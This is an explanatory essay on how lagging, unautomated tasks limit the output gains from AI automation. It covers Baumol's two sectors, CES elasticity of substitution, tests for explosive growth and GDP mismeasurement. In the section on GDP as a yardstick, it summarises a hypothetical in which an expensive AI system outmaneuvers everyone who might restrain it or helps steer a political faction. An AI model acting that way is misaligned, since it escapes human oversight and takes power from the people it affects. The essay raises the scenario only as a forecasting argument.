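# Lagging tasks and the economic effect of automating most cognitive work at once

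## Why a few unautomated tasks could hold back a whole economy

Growth economists have long studied how an economy's total output changes when some kinds of work become very cheap and others do not, since output depends on both. AI systems may become able to do most cognitive work (writing, programming, calculation, planning, analysis) over just a few years, while a minority of tasks still needs people, either because the work is physical or because a person must be accountable for the judgment. Total output might then jump, climb quickly for a time, or barely move.

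The argument for a sharp rise in output is that if machines do most of an economy's work for almost nothing, the people and money that used to go into that work can go elsewhere. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Economists usually call growth at that pace, about ten times today's rate, explosive.

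The case against a jump in output is that if every product still needs some human work, total output cannot get far ahead of that work. A new house, for example, takes drawings, permits, concrete and bricklayers. Free drawings make the house a little cheaper, but they don't help anyone lay bricks faster. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points to computing as a precedent. He observes that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix in an instant, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. US growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, even with the arrival of computers.

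*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) contrasts the hopes of AI researchers and chief executives with economists' papers in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040. It attributes most of the gap to the economists' belief in production bottlenecks. Part of the disagreement is about timing, with Bayesian Investor expecting automation to come sooner than Jones does. But two people who agreed on every date could still disagree about output if they had different views of how well plentiful work can substitute for scarce work.

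### Baumol's two sectors

The argument that lagging tasks can slow growth goes back to William Baumol, who wanted to explain why the costs of running American cities kept rising. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divided the economy into activities where output per hour of work grows every year and activities where it hardly grows. In manufacturing, labor is only a means of making the product, so the buyer of an air conditioner does not care how many hours went into it. In teaching or live music, the labor is more or less what people pay for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of work across its five players, and an audience would not welcome an attempt to reduce it.

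In a simple example, 50 of an economy's 100 workers teach and the other 50 make appliances. Each teacher gives one course a year, each factory worker makes one appliance a year, and wages are the only cost.

1. Factory productivity doubles, so that an appliance now takes half a year of work.
2. Factory wages double along with it. Schools have to match them or lose their teachers, so teachers' pay doubles too, although each teacher still gives one course. A course now costs twice as much as an appliance, and no school has become any worse at its job.
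3. Suppose households go on wanting one course for every appliance. Workers then leave the factories for the schools until the two outputs match again, which happens when 67 people teach and 33 make appliances.
4. Productivity in the factories keeps rising and the same thing happens again. After a tenfold rise, 91 of the 100 workers teach. After a hundredfold rise, 99 do.

Because wages are the only cost here, teaching's share of the workforce is also its cost share, or its share of total spending. That share has risen from 50 percent to 99 percent, while output has risen from 50 courses and 50 appliances to 99 of each. A hundredfold productivity gain in half the economy has not quite doubled total output. The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives about the same figure for an economy that produces think-pieces and buildings,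 where making writing a hundred times faster without changing construction may only double output.

In Baumol's notation the slow sector produces $Y_1 = aL_1$ and the fast sector $Y_2 = bL_2e^{rt}$, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two workforces, $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $r$ is the yearly growth of productivity in the fast sector. Wages grow at the rate $r$ everywhere. A unit of the slow good therefore costs $We^{rt}/a$, which rises without limit, and a unit of the fast good costs $W/b$ for good. If the ratio of the two outputs stays fixed, total output grows at the rate

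$$\frac{r}{1+Ke^{rt}}$$

where $K$ is a constant that depends on that ratio (it equals 1 in the example). With factory productivity rising 4 percent a year, the economy starts out growing at 2 percent. Some 58 years later, when a factory worker makes ten times as much, it grows at less than 0.4 percent, and after another 58 years at 0.04 percent. Economists call this the Baumol effect: activities whose productivity lags take up a rising share of costs and pull overall growth toward their own slow pace.

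The argument depends mostly on step 3, as Baumol knew, because a slow activity holds the economy back only to the extent that people insist on having it. He also worked through the case in which households keep the same split of spending instead of the same split of goods. In the example, 50 people would then go on teaching, the number of courses would stay at 50, and the factories would make 5,000 appliances. Growth, weighted by spending, would stay at 2 percent indefinitely. In practice, retailing and higher education kept their customers as their costs rose, while hand-made pottery and grand houses full of servants shrank into luxuries. Playing a quintet live took as much labor as ever, but recordings and broadcasts, whose productivity rose enormously, gave listeners a close substitute.

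### From sectors to tasks

AI usually takes over parts of a job and leaves the rest, so whole sectors are too coarse a unit for studying its effects. Most of the current literature uses tasks instead, where a task is any piece of work that production requires and that a person or a machine can do. A standard starting point is Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), though its subject is why countries with high productivity adopt labor-saving machines and others do not, and how much this widens the income gap between them.

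Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give Zeira's model in its simplest form. Output comes from multiplying the tasks together, with an exponent on each for its importance. One unit of labor does one unit of any task that nobody has automated. Once a machine exists for the task, a unit of capital can do it instead. Gathering up the terms gives

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

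where $K$ is now the stock of capital, $L$ is labor, $A$ is the general level of technology, and $\alpha$ is the combined importance of the automated tasks. If technology improves at a rate $g$, output per worker grows in the long run at $g/(1-\alpha)$, because extra output pays for extra machines, which produce more output. With $g$ at 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the work by importance, 2 percent when they do half and 10 percent when they do nine tenths.

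This formula expresses the optimists' intuition, but it fits history poorly. Machines have taken over one task after another since the Industrial Revolution, so under the formula, growth and capital's share of income should both have risen. In the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. One possible explanation, which Aghion and colleagues credit to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead dropped the assumption that tasks combine by simple multiplication.

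*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) explains how one weak link can sharply reduce the value of a product. It is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Kremer described production as a chain of tasks and gave each worker a quality score, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's step. The scores multiply, so ten workers who each score 0.95 deliver about 60 percent of full value. If flawless machines take over nine of the ten steps, the product keeps 95 percent of its value when the remaining worker scores 0.95, but only half when that worker scores 0.5. Further improvement in the machines would add no value. Kremer also ruled out making up for low quality by adding workers, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

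Kremer was writing about mistakes, and the growth literature has since applied his idea to the amounts of different inputs. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, gives the example of a sock factory in a poor country. Instructions for making socks are of little use to an owner who cannot import knitting machines, find spare parts, count on the electricity or get a license, and more of what the factory already has does little to help. With AI, a lagging task is one that people still do after machines have taken over most of the others. It becomes a weak link, or bottleneck, when doing more of the other tasks cannot make up for doing too little of it.

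### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how far plenty of one input makes up for scarcity of another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines σ as the percentage by which buyers increase the quantity of one input they purchase, relative to another, when its relative price falls by 1 percent. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

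The dividing line is at 1 because that is where an input's cost share switches from shrinking to growing as the input becomes plentiful. When σ is below 1, the input's price falls by more than its quantity rises, so its cost share shrinks, as food's did. When σ is above 1, the cost share grows, as it did for factory goods when they displaced handmade ones. When σ is 0, buyers want fixed proportions whatever the prices, such as two wheels for every bicycle frame. The households in the school-and-factory example had a σ of 0 when they insisted on one course per appliance, and a σ of 1 when they kept their spending split constant.

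To turn σ into a forecast of output, economists mostly use the CES production function, which assumes that σ stays the same however much of each input there is (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution). For two tasks, one that machines do in amount $M$ and one that people do in amount $H$, a convenient version is

$$Y = \left[\,s\,M^{\rho} + (1-s)\,H^{\rho}\,\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

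where $s$ is the machine task's cost share at the start, when $M$, $H$ and $Y$ all equal 1. At σ = 1 the exponent ρ is zero and the formula turns into the product $M^{s}H^{1-s}$, which is Zeira's case.

The two tasks now start with equal cost shares, and human work stays at 1 while machine work grows. The table shows total output as a multiple of its starting level, except in the last row, which shows the human task's cost share.

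| Machine work multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 31.6 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Human task's cost share at 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% | 3% |

At σ = 0.5 the exponent ρ is −1, and the machine term in the brackets is $0.5/M$. A thousandfold increase in $M$ shrinks that term almost to zero, so output approaches a ceiling of $Y = 1/0.5 = 2$. A tenfold increase already brings output most of the way there. The ceiling also depends on the starting shares, and would be ten instead of two if the human task began at 10 percent of costs. At σ = 1 output grows without limit, though far more slowly than $M$. At σ = 2 the machine term is $0.5\sqrt{M}$, which also grows without limit, so people's work soon hardly matters to the total.

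The example also keeps the number of people in the human task fixed. If people were at first split equally between the two tasks, and everyone displaced by machines moved to the human task, human work would double, and at σ = 0.5 the ceiling would rise from two to four. Economists call this movement of displaced workers and capital into the lagging tasks "reallocation". In Baumol's setting with fixed proportions, reallocation produced the entire gain, because no new courses could have been added without the new teachers.

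Machines can fully replace people at individual tasks even when σ is low. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes within any one task, and the firm uses whichever is cheaper. The low elasticity applies between tasks. A tractor replaces a person at tilling, but no amount of tilling replaces planting. With σ below 1, total output stays finite even if output in most of the tasks is infinite.

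The share of tasks that are automated is also a poor guide to their share of costs. In a growth model with CES production by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The fraction left to people shrinks toward zero, yet capital's share of income levels off at about a third and workers keep earning about two thirds. This happens because the tasks people still do become expensive enough to offset how few they are.

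Assuming that σ is constant is convenient, but doubtful over a thousandfold change. Trammell and Korinek point out that substituting between labor and capital may be easier or harder when one of them is scarce than when it is abundant, and that the ease of substitution may change over time for unrelated reasons. Estimates of σ come from much smaller changes in prices and quantities than those in the table.

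### What an estimate needs

Many cognitive skills may become automatable together because developers can train a foundation model, a large neural network, on a vast body of data and then adapt it to more and more tasks. Manual skill has come more slowly. A 2023 essay in The Gradient noted that fine motor control lagged far behind language models and that tying shoelaces was still an unsolved problem. Accountable judgment may also lag, even where machines are good at it, if patients, courts or shareholders want a person to answer for the result.

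Near-simultaneous automation of this kind would differ from the usual historical pattern. When machines improve gradually, Jones and Tonetti show, a firm hands over a task at the moment when the machine's cost equals the worker's, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity and the gain comes later, as the machine goes on improving. If AI instead took over hundreds of tasks at a small fraction of the wage, much of the gain would come with the switch. How large that gain would be, and how suddenly it would show up in output, depends on these quantities:

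- the cost share of the tasks that AI takes over, and the share that stays with people;
- the elasticity of substitution σ between those two groups of tasks;
- how much cheaper, and so how much more plentiful, the automated work becomes;
- how many displaced workers and how much capital can move into the lagging tasks;
- the number of years over which all this happens, since a doubling of output means growth of about 26 percent a year if it takes three years and a little over 2 percent if it takes thirty;
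- how much automated research speeds up the invention of better technology, which could raise the growth rate itself as well as the level of output;
- how long the lagging tasks go on needing people.

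## Deciding what would count as an economic discontinuity

People who disagree about whether economic output will jump often have different events in mind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) is sceptical that growth of 30 percent a year could ever last, but it still forecasts a speed-up, possibly a dramatic one, that fades as AI finishes spreading through the economy. It is a reply to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which counts even a single year of growth above 30 percent as explosive. Both could be right if growth passed 30 percent for a few years and then slowed.

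### A higher level, a higher rate, or a steady acceleration

Suppose an economy doubles its output over three years and then goes back to growing at 2 percent a year. Economists call this a level effect, a one-time rise that leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. Now suppose a second economy of the same initial size raises its growth rate from 2 percent to 6 percent and keeps it there, which is a growth effect. No single year in the second economy looks dramatic, but by year 17 its output has overtaken the first's.

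Growth can also speed up smoothly and look abrupt only afterwards. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* has an example in which AI can replace people at everything, so that total output is simply human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output starts at about a hundredth of that and triples every year. Total output then grows by 2 percent in the first year, 7 percent in the second, and after that by 20, 50 and 100 percent. Nothing special happened in the fifth year, since AI output had been tripling all along. (The example has no lagging tasks, which would hold the later figures down.)

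Whether a rise in growth would count as a discontinuity also depends on how much of world history it is compared with. According to Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. A rise to 30 percent would continue this pattern, but it would break sharply from the steady growth of about 2 percent over the past 150 years. Another LessWrong post, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, describes accelerating curves as "continuous, but fast". *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, similarly concedes that if AI helped to improve AI, each step would be only a little quicker than the one before, so strictly there would be no discontinuity, though people living through it might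 not notice the difference.

### The tests in use

The most common test is growth of 30 percent a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. At that rate the world economy doubles every 2.6 years. Erdil and Besiroglu require that a year's output exceed 130 percent of the highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a war or a pandemic would not qualify. The growth can have any cause and has no minimum duration, so a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output, passes the test if it happens quickly enough.

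Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test in a February 2018 blog post called *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the passage from AI having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. He calls it slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would involve rapid growth, since doubling in four years takes 19 percent a year. In the tripling example, output almost exactly doubles over the four years before the final one, so any ordinary growth in human output would make the takeoff just barely slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, total output would rise only about 50 percent in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast.

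AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for cases in which the economy doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. It found two, both before 3000 BC and one around the start of farming, though the data for that period are thin. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore have no parallel in the past 5,000 years. But his test does not apply to an economy that doubles once over three years and then slows down, because that economy never doubles in one year. This is a serious gap if lagging tasks cap the gain at two or three times today's output.

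AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) takes a third approach, measuring a jump by how many years early it arrives. If a quantity had been growing by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. Ten to a hundred years counts as moderate, and more than a hundred as large. For an economy that normally grows 2 percent a year, a doubling equals 35 years of progress and a tenfold rise equals 116. A doubling within one year would be a moderate discontinuity of 34 years, and a tenfold rise within ten years would be a large one of 106 years.

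These verdicts are rather sensitive to how one reads the data. If one checked that tenfold rise every year instead of once at the end, each year would show about 12 years of progress, and the first would barely count as a moderate discontinuity. The choice of past trend matters even more. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits an accelerating curve. One has to make the same choice between curves for world output.

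AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends, chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, and found that 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. A jump in a technical measure need not produce a jump in an economic one. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, but they did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar. Similarly, AI could acquire many skills in one year while the resulting rise in economic output was spread over twenty years.

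### Turning a total gain into annual growth

If output ends up $G$ times as high after $T$ years, its average growth rate is

$$g = G^{1/T} - 1$$

The last column of the table gives the longest period over which each of four gains would still average 30 percent a year.

| Total gain | Over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Averages 30% if spread over at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
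| 1.5 times | 50% | 14% | 4% | 1.4% | 1.5 years |
| 2 times | 100% | 26% | 7% | 2.3% | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 900% | 115% | 26% | 8% | 8.8 years |
| 100 times | 9,900% | 364% | 58% | 17% | 17.6 years |

If explosive growth means at least 30 percent a year, a doubling of output counts only if it happens in under three years, while a hundredfold gain can take 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu obtain a hundredfold gain in one worked case, with a tenth of tasks still unautomated, but they concede that the rise could take so long that growth would not reach 30 percent in any year.

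These figures are averages, and they exclude growth that would have happened anyway. Growth is seldom even during a real transition. A tenfold gain over ten years averages 26 percent a year, just short of the threshold, but if most of it came in the middle of the decade, growth would be well above 30 percent in several years. The length of the transition depends on adoption, investment and construction, which the section "Working out how fast the gain would arrive" discusses.

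### How GDP can mislead

All these tests need a measure of output, in practice gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services a country produces. As Philip Trammell, Korinek's co-author, explains, real GDP growth is an average of the growth in the quantities of different goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. Many statistical agencies keep updating these weights, which is called chain-weighting. So once automation has shrunk a good's share of spending, further increases in its quantity hardly affect real GDP growth.

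The choice of prices used to value output can change measured growth enormously. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, the two tasks can be treated as goods that households buy. The quantity of the machine-made good rises a thousandfold while the other stays fixed. Measured at the starting prices, output rises 500-fold, but at the final prices it rises by only a tenth of a percent. Chain-weighting with continuously updated weights gives a doubling, as does the CES formula. If tastes stay the same, the doubling correctly reflects the Baumol effect.

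New goods are harder to handle because they have no earlier price for comparison. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites economist Jerry Hausman's estimate that US figures overstated inflation in telephone services by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones. Trammell argues that with self-replicating, general-purpose robots, prosperity could explode without GDP exploding, or the reverse. The forum post *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* agrees that this gap between GDP and prosperity is real and underrated, but does not treat it as a strong reason to expect slow GDP growth after full automation.

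Statistics built on revenue don't count the output of chatbots that people use for free. If a family replaces a paid tutor with a free chatbot, measured output can fall even if the child learns as much as before. Businesses pay for AI, but mostly as an input to something else, so its value is counted as part of the final product rather than separately. *AI Dark Output*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, suggests that unmeasured output of this sort could one day make up most economic activity, but this is a guess about the future.

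Korinek and McKelvey tried to estimate how much growth from AI is missing from GDP statistics. They estimate that US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while the price of AI output of a given quality fell by about 94 percent a year. Together with faster chips and better algorithms, this implies that the amount of AI work done, adjusted for quality, rose by more than 2,000 percent a year. If those quality gains had passed straight into final products, they would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey treat these figures as upper bounds, partly because they infer quality from benchmark tests whose link to economic value is uncertain. Even at the upper bounds, growth would be far below 30 percent. They expect the statistics to miss more if AI replaces human labor across the economy, because people's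 limited time and attention constrained the benefits of earlier digital technology.

Profits can also be missing from GDP because of where a sale takes place. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, follows a chip through a simplified supply chain. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make the chip and sells it abroad for $40,000 to a foreign server maker. An American data center then buys it inside a server for $50,000. GDP includes the $50,000 as domestic spending and subtracts the same amount as an import. Nvidia's $30,000 should be added as an export, but the chip was never shipped from the United States and no foreign company paid separately for the design, so the recorded American contribution is zero.

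Epoch AI checked this account with the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles US GDP. Using Nvidia's US operating income as a stand-in for the missing value, it estimates that US growth over the past year was about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported. If Nvidia's profits kept growing exponentially, the shortfall would approach 2 percentage points a year by the end of 2028. Taiwan's accounts rightly exclude the same value, so it is also missing from gross world product, the series used for both the 30 percent test and Christiano's. The value does appear in gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending, but that series has its own errors and was 0.9 percent below GDP in early 2026. International guidelines from 2025 call for counting such sales as exports, but the bureau took five years to make the previous round of changes.

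An error of 0.3 percentage points is large when official growth is 1.5 percent a year, and it could delay recognition of an early acceleration, but it could not hide a doubling of output in three years.

### Whether GDP is the right yardstick at all

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind AI Impacts' search for early doublings, has a more basic objection. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that what matters most about AI is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce its dangers, and that this could come years before growth picks up. Advances in AI would lead to both, but faster growth would take longer because it requires designing products, building factories and running AI for less than it costs to employ people. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be useless for speeding up the world economy,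 but it might still be enough to steer a political faction.

Kokotajlo describes two futures in which Christiano's test misleads. In one, companies take years to deploy new AI systems, so there is plenty of warning and public alarm, but growth then leaps from 3 percent to 300 percent without a period near 30 percent. This counts as fast under the test. In the other, a government builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought and soon outmaneuvers everyone who might restrain it. This counts as slow, because the system is so expensive that output still doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Kokotajlo compares this to European empire. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity.

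Christiano used output because he thought it should be a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post also disputed its history. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries, so an attentive observer in 1700 would have seen an acceleration. Kokotajlo granted that the episode supported him less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries was a better guide than the world total. He maintained his main claim that power and output can diverge.

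That claim seems right, and it is a good reason not to infer safety from flat GDP. It matters less when the question is how much more an economy would produce, because output is then what we are trying to explain, rather than a proxy.

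## Calculating the largest one-time gain

Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than 20 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu obtain a hundredfold gain when a tenth of tasks remain unautomated and work on the rest is unlimited. Both calculations use a CES production function with σ below 1, and both are algebraically sound. They differ in how much of the economy lags, in the value of σ, and in what happens to the workers and equipment that AI replaces.

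### If the lagging tasks keep their present inputs

Let $f$ be the cost share of the lagging tasks before automation. The CES formula is then

$$Y = \left[(1-f)M^{\rho} + fH^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $M$ (the work that AI takes over), $H$ (the lagging work) and $Y$ again start at 1. In the earlier example with equal shares and σ at 0.5, output approached a ceiling of 2. The ceiling for any $f$, and any σ below 1, follows in three steps.

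1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the $M$ term shrinks to zero as machine work grows without limit.
2. The lagging tasks keep the people and equipment they had, so $H$ is still 1 and only $f$ remains inside the brackets.
3. Output is therefore $f^{1/\rho}$. Because $1/\rho$ equals $-\sigma/(1-\sigma)$, and a negative power of $f$ is a positive power of $1/f$, output rises by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

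The same result follows from the Baumol effect. In a CES economy where the amount of lagging work is fixed, each 1 percent rise in output raises the lagging tasks' cost share by $(1-\sigma)/\sigma$ percent. Output can rise only until that share reaches 100 percent. At σ = 0.5, the share grows in proportion to output, so if the lagging tasks start at two thirds of costs, output can rise by half. At σ = 0.3, the share grows by about 2.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in output, so from the same starting share it reaches 100 percent when output has risen by only 19 percent.

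Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain for software and for cognitive work. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so $f$ is 0.98. Unlimited software would raise GDP by 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3, by 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 6 percent at σ = 0.75. For cognitive work, about two thirds of GDP goes to labor, and they suppose that AI automates half of that, or a third of GDP. Their preferred σ of 0.3 then gives the 19 percent gain (their March 2026 draft has 18 percent, a small error). The gain is 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and output more than triples at σ = 0.75. Bayesian Investor reports that Jones uses a σ of 0.2, which would lower the gain from 19 percent to 11 percent.

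In a talk in May 2026, Jones gave the rule of thumb that unlimited amounts of a task raise GDP by that task's share of GDP. This approximates the formula at σ = 0.5, where the gain is the automated share divided by the lagging share. The approximation is close for a share as small as software's, but far too low for large shares. For a third of GDP, the gain is 50 percent instead of 33, and for nine tenths it is 900 percent instead of 90.

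That difference matters for another of his illustrations, in which making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong may still have only a modest effect. If all 20 links cost the same, output would rise 2.3-fold at σ = 0.3 and 6.7-fold at σ = 0.5. An economy growing 2 percent a year would need about 41 years to achieve even the smaller gain. If only 5 percent of tasks could never be automated, the same formula would give a 3.6-fold gain at σ = 0.3 and a 20-fold gain at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti point out that growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

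All these figures assume that the people whose work AI takes over do nothing else useful. In the cognitive case, workers who now earn a third of GDP would either sit idle or add to output that is already unlimited. That is unlikely to last, and Jones and Tonetti use the calculation only as a first step toward a fuller model in which workers can move to other work.

### If all inputs move into the lagging tasks

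Once machine work is unlimited, output is proportional to $H$. Ten percent more nursing, wiring, bricklaying and other lagging work would raise output by 10 percent. The next step is to calculate how far $H$ could rise if displaced workers and capital moved into the lagging tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that all of them do. In their model, the economy has a very large number of equally important tasks and a fixed total stock of inputs that can go to any task. They deliberately don't specify what these inputs are.

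1. Before automation, the best plan is to spread the inputs evenly, because the tasks are complements. Each task gets 1 unit.
2. AI then takes over all but a fraction $f$ of the tasks and frees the inputs that were doing them. Since every task costs the same at the start, $f$ is both the fraction of tasks that lag and their initial cost share.
3. All the inputs crowd into the lagging tasks, which now get $1/f$ units each. If a tenth of tasks lag, each gets ten times as much as before.
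4. Output is proportional to lagging work, so the gain is the one from the fixed-input formula multiplied by $1/f$:

$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)} \times \frac{1}{f} = \left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With $f$ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, unlimited machine work raises output tenfold and reallocation raises it tenfold again, which together give the hundredfold gain.

The same exponent appears in Jones and Tonetti's fuller model. When people are equally good at every task, concentrating them on the fraction $f$ of tasks that machines cannot do raises labor's productivity by exactly this power of $1/f$. So the two papers agree about what reallocation does in theory.

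### Amdahl's law as a special case

Computer engineers have long used a simple version of the reallocation formula. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a program that engineers cannot speed up limits how fast the whole program can run. If a program takes 100 minutes and 10 of them resist any improvement, then even an instantaneous version of the rest leaves a 10-minute program, a tenfold speedup. In general, if a fraction $f$ of the running time stays as it is and the rest becomes $p$ times faster, the speedup is

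$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/p}$$

and as $p$ grows without limit this approaches $1/f$.

The reallocation formula gives the same answer as Amdahl's formula when σ is zero, because the exponent $1/(1-\sigma)$ is then 1. The school-and-factory example has fixed proportions, so its σ is zero. With $f$ at one half and factory productivity up a hundredfold, Amdahl's formula gives 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98, the same near-doubling as before.

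By contrast, the fixed-input formula gives no gain at σ = 0, because its exponent becomes zero. Amdahl's law allows a gain because it assumes reallocation, in that a processor moves to the slow part of a program as soon as it finishes the fast part. People who cite the law as a reason to expect little from AI are therefore assuming that a displaced accountant can switch to lagging work as easily as a processor switches between instructions.

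It also follows that if reallocation is complete and machine work is unlimited, the gain is at least $1/f$, however low σ is. With a tenth of tasks lagging, output rises at least tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu say that values of ρ below about −2, meaning a σ below one third, would block massive increases in output. This seems inconsistent with their own formula, which still gives a 32-fold gain at ρ = −2 when $f$ is 0.1. The gain is small only if many tasks lag, people cannot move between tasks, or machine work stays well short of unlimited.

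### From 19 percent to a hundredfold

The table shows output after automation as a multiple of its starting level. In the "stay" columns, the lagging tasks keep their current inputs, and in the "move" columns, all inputs go into the lagging tasks.

| Lagging cost share | σ = 0, stay | σ = 0, move | σ = 0.3, stay | σ = 0.3, move | σ = 0.5, stay | σ = 0.5, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
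| Two thirds | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.69 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| A quarter | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.81 | 7.25 | 4.00 | 16.0 |
| A tenth | 1.00 | 10.0 | 2.68 | 26.8 | 10.0 | 100 |

The gain is a factor of 1.19 when lagging tasks make up two thirds of costs, σ is 0.3 and nobody moves. Raising σ to 0.5 increases the gain to 1.5, and also letting everyone move increases it to 2.25. Cutting the lagging share to a tenth then increases it to 100, so this last change multiplies output by 44.

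The order matters, because the changes amplify each other. If the lagging share falls first, while σ is still 0.3 and nobody moves, output goes only from 1.19 to 2.68. But whether the changes come early or late, the lagging share makes the most difference, reallocation comes next and σ comes last. That is somewhat surprising, given how much of the published argument is about σ. (It would not hold if σ came close to 1, where both formulas give gains without limit.)

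Much of the gap between the two headline figures therefore comes from different assumptions about what AI automates. Jones and Tonetti consider AI that takes over cognitive work worth a third of GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that takes over nine tenths of all tasks, which would have to include a great deal of physical work. If cognitive work alone became unlimited and two thirds of costs lagged, the gain would be between 19 percent and 125 percent for a σ of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how many workers moved to the lagging tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they have no good information about the lagging share, $f$, and that nothing in this argument rules out 25 percent or more. At 25 percent, with σ at 0.5, their hundredfold gain becomes sixteenfold. They rate the argument as less robust than their other cases for explosive growth and advise against relying on it if those fail.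 The next two sections discuss the size of the lagging share and which σ is realistic.

### Very large productivity instead of unlimited productivity

No machine does unlimited work, and the two headline results depend on that assumption to very different degrees.

The 19 percent gain hardly depends on the assumption that cognitive work becomes unlimited. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3 and lagging tasks account for two thirds of costs, doubling the amount of cognitive work would raise output by 14 percent, and increasing it tenfold would raise output by almost the full 19 percent.

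The hundredfold gain requires an enormous amount of machine work. Suppose σ is 0.5 and everyone has moved into the lagging tenth of tasks, so that those tasks get ten times their former inputs. Output then rises tenfold if AI supplies ten times as much of the automated work as before, 53-fold if it supplies a hundred times as much, and 92-fold if it supplies a thousand times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu point out the general limit. If AI only ever adds nine times the input that people already provide, output can rise at most tenfold, even if AI can do every task.

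They also doubt that there would be enough computing power. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, assuming a human brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. The United States alone has a labor force of about 165 million. So if software as capable as a person and no more efficient than a brain had appeared that year, it could not have raised the amount of work done on most tasks, let alone made it unlimited. At $10^{16}$ operations a second, their high estimate for the brain, the hardware could run only 10 million simulated workers.

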